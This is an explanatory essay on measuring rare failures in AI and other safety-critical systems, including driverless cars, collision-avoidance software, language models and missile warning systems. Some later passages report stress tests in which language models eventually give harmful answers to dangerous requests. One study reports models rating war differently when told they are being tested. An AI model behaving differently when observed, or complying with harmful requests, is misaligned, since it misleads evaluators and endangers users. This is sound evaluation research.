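Demands are not independent when they come in clusters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the air force collects 3,000 pictures, 300 from each of ten towns. Pictures of one town share the same light, building style and camera, so a model that handles one correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each cluster and r is the correlation within it. If r is 0.1, the 3,000 pictures count as only about 97 independent ones. If the model made no errors, they would support a claimed failure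 rate of about 1 in 32, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent pictures would support.

Pan and colleagues encountered this problem in data from road tests of driverless cars. They analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when cars from four companies left autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce, and Pony AI's had about three times. Waymo's rate appeared to fall slightly over the period, but after allowing for the extra variance, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

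### When the system changes

The assumption that the system stays the same is especially doubtful for learned systems. Developers retrain them on new data and replace them with new models, and strictly speaking each new version starts with a record of zero demands. Pan and colleagues argue that changes elsewhere in the configuration, such as a new prompt, tool, policy or workflow, can also invalidate earlier evidence. If a system improves itself, they would treat each change it keeps as a repair and require engineers to requalify the system.

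Repeating the tests takes a lot of work. Showing that a model fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. The Pentagon has a 30-day target for adopting new models. To finish this one test in that time, its testers would have to check 1,000 answers a day and find no errors.

Even a small change can be reason to discard all the evidence about the old version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a small repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable that fault could make the system. They cite evidence that some large programs reach a point where the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. The risk is greater in a learned system because its internal numbers are entangled.

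The value of the old evidence depends on how sure engineers are that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious rule for handling a doubtful assumption, which is to suppose that the system will fail whenever the assumption is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version is known to fail on 1 demand in 10,000 and that engineers are 99 percent sure the new one is no worse. Under this rule, the new version's chance of failing on its next demand could be as high as 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 99. Almost all of that figure comes from the 1 percent doubt about the update.

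Engineers can regain some of this confidence with fewer new tests than they would need if they started from nothing. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for calculating how many. Engineers state only the prior belief they are prepared to defend, for example that they are 90 percent sure the new version fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000. The calculation then assumes the worst about everything they left unstated. If the version must meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, the worst case is that the other 10 percent of the probability lies just above that limit, where a test has the most trouble detecting it. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the version meets the limit is at least

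0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

The Bayesian probability that the version is good enough reaches 95 percent after about 830 demands, while the zero-failure rule needs 2,995. The comparison is rough because the zero-failure rule does not provide that probability. If the engineers are only 50 percent sure beforehand, they need about 3,270 demands, so their prior belief saves them no testing.

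The 90 percent figure also needs evidence. To reach it under the track-record formula, a developer who started with no opinion would need eight successive updates that all kept failures to 1 in 10,000, and confirming each one would take about 30,000 demands. After two such updates, the formula gives 75 percent, and the new version would need about 2,050 demands.

### Ways round the problem

Aircraft and reactors often carry several copies of a part so that one failure does no harm. Suppose three versions of a program vote on each output, and the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails with probability p, and they fail independently, the system fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in a million demands, so the system would fail about 3 times in a trillion demands. If it votes once a second, its chance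 of failing in an hour would be about 1 in 100 million. Testers can verify a rate of one in a million, so independence would let them claim a reliability far beyond what they could measure. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and tested them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

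Using different versions improves reliability, according to Littlewood and Strigini, but by much less than it would if failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, which can make versions fail together even if they were developed separately. A picture full of smoke, for example, is likely to be hard for every model, whoever trained it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 input in 100 is hard and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in a million, but in this example they fail together on 1 in 10,000.

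A long test with no joint failures does not prove independence either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would calculate that the system fails about once in 3 billion hours, but its real failure rate would be hundreds of times higher.

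A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine tests, design reviews, proofs and experience with similar products. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar document for AI that would also list which changes require engineers to renew the evidence. Such a document makes its assumptions visible so that critics can challenge them, but it cannot make up for missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that even rigorously combining a good development record with a long test without failures raises confidence only modestly. Under their cautious rule, if there is a 1 in 100 chance that a key assumption in a safety case is false, engineers cannot claim a failure probability much below 1 in 100.

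Civil aviation avoided the problem by setting no numerical requirement for software errors. According to the certification guidance of the time, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, no available method of estimating these errors was trustworthy enough. The guidance prescribed good development practice and documentation instead. In their view, this falls far short of showing that the software meets the target.

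A more promising approach is to design the whole installation so that no piece of software has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to get the rest of the required safety from separate mechanisms. A test team can run the 30,000 demands needed to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 if it can generate realistic ones.

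Proving a rate of one failure in a billion hours is difficult, but reliability is still worth measuring where tests can reach the target. Many uses need a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and in some of them the system replaces people who fail fairly often. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk to patients, partly by operating where human surgeons cannot. Without a numerical target, a dangerous machine could be approved, but requiring aviation's level of proof could keep a useful one from patients.

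### Driverless cars

Driving is common, and police and insurers keep extensive records of how often people crash, so much of the evidence that is missing elsewhere can be gathered. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American traffic was killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would therefore have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

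Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has almost driven that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

Nonfatal crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so researchers could compare their rates sooner. The newest peer-reviewed comparison on Waymo's list is a 2025 paper by the company's own researchers, covering 56.7 million miles. It divides crashes into eleven types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers.

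Researchers outside the company have reached similar results. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the crash rates of highly automated cars and human drivers. Raw counts are misleading because the companies had to report even a scrape, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read accounts of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 percent of them to the police.

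Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40, so 50 million miles were enough to show a large difference in crashes overall.

They were not enough for rarer kinds of crash. Only three of the 64 involved a cyclist, and the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's cars could have been much safer than human drivers around cyclists or much more dangerous. More driving has since reduced the uncertainty. Waymo now reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 it would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

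Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, but this is very weak evidence that they have fewer than human drivers. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, a rate that would produce about 1.1 in 50 million. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none over that distance. By the zero-failure rule, it would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that Waymo's rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars have since driven farther than that, but the company's main comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together. Its cars had about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

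The comparisons have other limits. The 50 million miles included no freeways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which reduced the number of people who could be hurt. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the average driver does not make a car safe. Insurance data partly address the choice of human benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that used people driving the latest cars as one benchmark. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than those drivers.

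The miles also combine the records of many software versions, each of which Waymo assesses before approving its release. Teoh and colleagues point out that earlier studies, done when the technology was less developed, found reductions of 64 and 55 percent, compared with 68 percent in theirs. These results are good evidence about how Waymo develops and releases software, but the argument relies on its track record, and one bad update could still break the pattern.

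The evidence also does not transfer easily to other places or companies. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below it in San Francisco and 3 percent above it in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only two crashes. Cruise, a rival, had 41 comparable crashes without a driver, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate because only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

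All of this evidence comes from cars already on public roads. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a version is ready and crash rates to check that decision afterwards. The first passengers in its driverless cars had to ride before anyone had a crash record large enough to show how safe the cars were.

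## Estimating failure on tasks that are rarely or never seen

Waymo can count crashes because its cars are on the road every day, but an air force may go decades without a war in which to count its building model's errors. Engineers have several methods for estimating failures they have seldom or never observed, and the choice depends on what is rare.

### Three kinds of rarity

Sometimes the whole task is rare, as fighting a war is for most armies. Testers then have to use substitutes, such as simulations, exercises and games.

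Some common tasks involve rare conditions. People drive every day, for example, but seldom through thick fog at night. Testers know about this condition in advance, so they can seek it out or simulate it, measure how the system performs, and then weight the results by how rarely such fog occurs. This is the idea behind importance sampling.

A failure can also be rare in ordinary conditions. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply with the same request. Testers don't know in advance which attempts will fail, so they either search for failures, as in adaptive stress testing, or measure near-failures and extrapolate.

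Engineers may reclassify a problem as they learn more about it. Before the Israeli data arrived, a Patriot losing track of a Scud would have looked like a rare failure in ordinary conditions. The data linked the fault to long running times, which testers could reproduce at will.

### Importance sampling

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's pedestrian detector operates in thick fog at night on 1 demand in 10,000 and fails on 20 percent of those demands. If it never fails otherwise, its overall failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000 demands.

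Ordinary testing would take about 500,000 demands to produce ten failures. Nearly all of those demands would be in clear conditions, and an estimate based on ten failures would still typically be off by about a third.

Testers who use importance sampling run 1,000 tests in fog instead. They see about 200 failures, which puts the failure rate in fog at 20 percent, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Because fog was present in every test but arises on only 1 real demand in 10,000, they count each failure as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimated overall failure rate is 200 × 0.0001 / 1,000, which is again 2 in 100,000. Ordinary testing would need about 12.5 million demands to be as precise.

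In general, testers sample each situation x with a probability q(x) that favours the interesting situations, and weight each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of x in real use. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests. The estimate is right on average if p is right and the tests could have produced every situation in which the system fails.

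The first requirement is easy to get wrong. If fog really arises on 1 demand in 1,000, the true failure rate is 20 in 100,000, ten times the estimate. Testers would not discover the mistake by running more tests in fog, because those tests only make the 20 percent more precise. They can check the frequency of fog separately, and fairly easily, by recording the weather without waiting for failures. In 100,000 ordinary demands, they would meet fog about 10 times if the original figure were right and about 100 times if fog arose on 1 demand in 1,000.

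The second requirement is harder to check. The fog tests provide no information about failures in clear weather. By the zero-failure rule, it would take about 300,000 more tests without a failure to show that such failures occur on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that test results can give no sign that a kind of failure was overlooked. As an invented example, suppose that a sensor's errors follow a bell curve, and that the system fails if a reading is at least 5 standard deviations too high or at least 4 too low. Testers who know only about the high readings concentrate their tests there. They estimate about 3 failures in 10 million demands, with a small margin of error, but the true rate is about 3 in 100,000. Ordinary testing would be slow, but it would have a chance of finding the failures caused by low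 readings.

Arief and colleagues propose training a classifier to draw a boundary around the whole failure region, so that any error makes the estimate too high. Their guarantee depends on an assumption about the region's shape.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events make a system harder to train and to test. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) use the quoted phrase for situations where the events that matter are so rare that most available data contain little information about them.

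Training adjusts a network's internal numbers by averaging the changes calculated from many examples. Changes calculated from driving on a quiet road are mostly noise with respect to safety, and they cancel out on average. The useful signal comes from the rare dangerous moments. Liu and Feng show that if dangerous moments make up one example in a million, the variance of the average is at least a million times what it would be if the quiet examples added no noise. The result assumes that the size of the changes is unrelated to whether an example is dangerous. They think this simplifying assumption is most plausible early in training.

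One remedy is to train only on dangerous moments, which someone must first identify. The training data must include near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as crashes. A crash recording may also include a long stretch of uneventful driving before anything goes wrong.

Importance sampling is of limited help in complex traffic because the variance of its estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables in a scene, such as the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of every other road user. Liu and Feng report that most such tests had therefore covered only short stretches of driving with few other vehicles.

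They also judged in 2022 that driverless cars were still well short of human safety. Waymo's record has since made that judgement out of date in the cities it serves. The rates of the rarest events are still hard to estimate, which is why 50 million miles of driving provided so little evidence about crashes with cyclists.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Testers who don't know what causes a system to fail can have a computer search for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to find the most likely route to a failure. The method uses a simulator of the system and its surroundings, including disturbances such as gusts of wind or another driver's movements. A learning algorithm chooses these disturbances, which an ordinary simulation would draw at random. The algorithm earns a reward for causing a failure or coming close to one, and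 a larger reward if the disturbances it used were probable. After many attempts, it returns the best sequence of disturbances it has found.

The reward for probability matters because a search can almost always find some way to cause a failure, however unlikely. For example, an oncoming car could swerve across the road too late for any driver to avoid it. Engineers learn more from a collision that takes only a few ordinary mistakes.

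Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. They counted a near-collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three.

In several of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the messages the system exchanged between pairs could conflict, and all three pilots received the same instruction. The developers already knew about the second problem and were working on it.

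The 18 percent is not a failure rate, because the encounters began with aircraft likely to come into conflict and the algorithm then chose disturbances to make things worse. In an ordinary simulation of almost 6 million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had about 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 2.2 for the system it was due to replace. The other 82 searches do not show that those encounters were safe, because Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no near-collision was possible or the algorithm had failed to find one.

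Stress testing is therefore better for finding faults to repair than for estimating how often they occur. Deciding whether to repair a fault still takes judgement, since making ACAS X intervene earlier would also produce more unnecessary alerts.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and searches for cases where only one fails. Lee and colleagues used it to look for encounters that ACAS X handled worse than its predecessor, and found such encounters from 10 of 2,700 starting positions. The variant could be useful for learned systems that developers update often, because it looks directly for situations where the new version is worse.

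### Extrapolating from near-failures

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that produced a safe answer once may still produce a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when asked each one 10,000 times.

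Sampling that many answers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers adapted importance sampling. They altered the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, collected its answers, and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internals and relies on a second model to judge which answers are harmful.

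The estimates also changed greatly with wording. The estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but it was about 1 in 5 for the worst of 25 innocent rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

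Other researchers have estimated how often a model produces a particular output across many different inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and that both did better than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. One method it describes splits the model's internal signals into two parts and recombines them. This can bias the estimate if the parts are not independent.

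A developer usually wants to know something broader, namely how bad the worst query will be once the public has sent a great many. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a much smaller test. They estimate the probability p that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries scoring above ψ, is close to a straight line at the top end:

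log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten points. The worst of n queries should be the one that about 1 query in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line holds, it shrinks by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 and then to about 1.7. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is therefore about a 1 in 50 chance of a harmful answer, though no query in the test came close to that.

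Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the test sizes, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50, but most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error was less than 2 percentage points. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

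These results have limits. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, not of harmful instructions in general. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. The most important limit is that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, while Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and users find new purposes for it.

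Later work has addressed the first limit but shown how serious the last one is. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer instead of a single sentence, and predicted the worst case well on queries they had held back. But they had randomly split rewordings of the same 309 requests between the test and the held-back set, so the test included a rewording of nearly every held-back query.

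Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They attribute such errors partly to rare types of input. If one prompt in a hundred million is of a type the model fails on, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, so the line fitted to the test will describe only the common types. Ten billion prompts from the public will contain about a hundred of the rare type.

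Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast, training it so that its riskiest inputs fall on the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. But the training data have to include the rare types of input, and the researchers tested the result only on types the model had trained on.

### Simulations and exercises

When the whole task is rare, testers need a substitute for it. Pan and colleagues recommend testing a system first in representative conditions and then at the edges, where failures become more likely or more severe. They describe three ways to speed up the second stage: running the task more often, making the inputs harder, and making the environment harsher. For the hypothetical building model, this could mean labelling archive pictures around the clock, adding decoys to the pictures, and covering them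 with artificial smoke.

Failure estimates from a simulation depend on its assumptions. Lee and colleagues' two-aircraft tests drew encounters from a statistical model of American air traffic, based on a large body of radar data. But the simulated sensors had no noise, and the simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. The simulator also left out the early warnings that pilots receive about nearby traffic, so some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced are even less likely in reality than in the simulation. Liu and Feng point out that small errors in modelling other drivers matter a great deal when the behaviour being studied has a probability of about one in a million.

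Engineers can check a simulator by comparing its output with real events. Aviation and driving provide many such events, at least for common situations. A war simulator can be compared only with past wars, which were fought with different weapons against different opponents.

Exercises avoid some of these problems because the equipment, the weather and the people are real. They also provide reliable ground truth. An air force that hides vehicles and puts out decoys on its own training range knows which buildings its model has mislabelled. But it cannot reproduce an enemy's ingenuity, because its own staff designed the decoys.

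Even a perfect exercise would leave the weighting problem from importance sampling, because nobody knows beforehand how common each condition will be in the war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model mislabels 2 percent of buildings in clear pictures and 15 percent in smoky ones. If smoke covers 10 percent of the buildings in the war, the overall error rate will be 3.3 percent, and if it covers 60 percent, the rate will be 9.8 percent. The air force can plan for the worst condition it has tested and assume that 15 percent of labels will be wrong, but this is a sound upper limit only if no condition in the war is harder for the model than smoke.

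### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have also put language models into simulated international crises. The largest recent study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. The researchers are concerned that models may shape the advice leaders receive, even if humans keep control of nuclear weapons.

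Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In each escalation scenario, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses among five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which state the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered every version five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers across all 151 scenarios.

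All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. This share ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Most of the nuclear answers were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers.

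Some of this variation comes from the test settings, which allowed randomness in the models' word choice. Reducing that randomness might make the answers agree more often, but it would not make them better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

Models can also be inconsistent without a multiple-choice format, so the format is not the only cause. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five older models that answered in their own words, and found differences in meaning well beyond changes of phrasing.

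The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some of the difference may be appropriate given the states' different nuclear doctrines. An earlier study described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found models most aggressive when they played the United States. That study used other models and was not limited to nuclear options, so both results can be right, but neither gives a general measure of how aggressive a model is.

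Longer games are more realistic but provide fewer cases. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises, with 329 turns in all. No model chose to give in or withdraw. Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline. This reversal comes from only six games, and the games with deadlines used different crisis scenarios, so other features of the scenarios may have contributed.

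A comparison with people does not necessarily supply the missing standard of correctness. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as students who had taken part in four crisis simulations. The models matched the students' choices in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so the second-round agreement was about what random choice would produce. These results do not show whether the models or the students chose better, and the students were not experienced commanders.

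Crisis games can therefore provide evidence against relying on a model. If its advice changes when someone asks the same question again, an officer has reason not to act on a single answer. The games cannot provide a failure rate, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the scenarios or how often each would arise. Jensen and colleagues also found that the options offered constrained the results. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and 39 percent of the others, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions.

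Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, in 32 scenarios that varied factors such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Adding one sentence, which told the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, lowered every model's rating and reduced the average from 20.7 to 7.3. The reasons behind the ratings appeared to change too. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the added sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models with it. The experiment shows that a tester can change the result by mentioning the test, but not that the models were being deceptive.

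### Situations nobody listed

All these methods estimate failures only in situations that someone thought to include. An adaptive search can find failures its designers didn't expect, but only from combinations of disturbances that they built into the simulator. An extreme-value forecast can cover queries worse than any in the test, but only if they are of the same kinds as those tested.

Under the cautious rule from the previous section, engineers would count every unlisted situation as a failure. If 1 demand in 1,000 is unlisted, they cannot claim a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 for the pedestrian detector, however well the fog tests went. A driverless car company can estimate how common such situations are by recording how often its cars still meet something new, but no such record exists for a war that has not started.

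## Why alarms of very rare events are often false

Rare events cause another problem, even when engineers know a system's error rates exactly. A system that watches for a very rare event can be right on nearly every day it runs and still give mostly false alarms.

### Base rates

In an invented example, missile attacks happen once every 50 years on average. A warning system detects 99 percent of them and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 of the days without an attack.

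In 5,000 years there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. The same period contains about 1.83 million days, so there would also be about 183 false alarms. Only 99 of the 282 alarms, or about 35 percent, would be real. For 99 percent of alarms to be real, the system could raise only one false alarm in those 5,000 years. Demonstrating that rate under the zero-failure rule would take 15,000 years without a false alarm.

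The base rate is how often an event occurs among all the cases examined. Bayes' theorem combines it with new evidence, and the calculation is simplest in odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack) / (chance of an alarm if there is none)

The odds of an attack on any given day are about 1 to 18,262. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.99/0.0001, or 9,900. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.54 to 1, which is a probability of 35 percent, as before. The alarm is strong evidence, but an attack was so unlikely beforehand that it remains less likely than not.

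Detecting every attack would barely change the share of alarms that are real, which depends much more on the base rate, or how often attacks happen. If attacks came once in 500 years, only 5 percent of alarms would be real. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack on a given day to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would be 91 percent likely to be real. Nobody knows the base rate for nuclear attack, because no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so an officer judging an alarm has to start from a guess.

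### When to act on an alarm

An alarm that is probably false may still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of ignoring a real one. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If losing the bombers on the ground would be 1,000 times as bad as starting their engines for nothing, crews should start the engines whenever p is above about 0.1 percent. The invented system's 35 percent is well above that threshold. If launching missiles on a false alarm would be 99 times as bad as failing to launch them during a real attack, a president should launch only when p is above 99 percent. These ratios are also invented, and no test of the warning system could provide the real ones, because they depend on how people value the outcomes.

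Designers face the same trade-off when they set a sensor's sensitivity. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, explains that American satellites detect launches by the heat of a rocket motor, and that other things in the air and on the ground can look similar. A sensor sensitive enough to catch every launch will therefore raise many false alarms.

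The Americans dealt with this by responding in stages. From January 1979 through June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four cases went on to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers. None reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president.

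### Adding a second sensor

Suppose the country with the invented system adds a second sensor, as good as the first, and treats an alarm as real only if both report an attack. If the sensors' errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same day about once in 270,000 years, and 99.98 percent of the alarms they both raise will be real. But the pair will miss about 2 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent.

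If 1 in 10 of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, joint false alarms will occur about once every 270 years, and only 84 percent of joint alarms will be real. If the proportion is 1 in 100, 98 percent of joint alarms will be real, which is still below the 99 percent target.

The best second sensor therefore works differently from the first. The American satellites detect heat, while the radars track the missile itself, so something that causes an error in one is unlikely to affect the other. But this protects only against sensor errors. A fault in the computers that combine and display the data can make them show an attack that neither sensor detected.

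### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed an attack by over 200 submarine-launched missiles because test data had entered the live computers. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real, presumably because the test was meant to resemble one. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

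The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, received some of the sensor data directly and noticed within a minute that it contradicted the screens. Brown wrote that an emergency conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard.

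Test data entered the live system twice more the following March. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that a general was monitoring both tests and that everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of the second. The staff recognized both errors at once. Unlike the officers on duty in November, they had good reason to expect a false alarm.

In June 1980, a faulty chip caused a false alarm of a missile attack. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what the other posts were seeing.

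Early on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC still ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's screen cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen later showed 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and officers at different posts saw different numbers. Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes. After 24 minutes the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off as a result.

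Hart and Goldwater say the officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a minute-by-minute reconstruction, finds this explanation far too generous because NORAD had already assessed the data as false.

On 6 June the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The software had been changed after the first alarm, but the change did not catch the fault, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

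SAC's first response fits the calculation above. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, explains that SAC took this step even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because the bombers would have only minutes to escape. The response on 6 June is harder to defend, because by then everyone knew about the fault. Starting the engines also carries risks. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and respond with one of their own, a defence official could not promise that they wouldn't.

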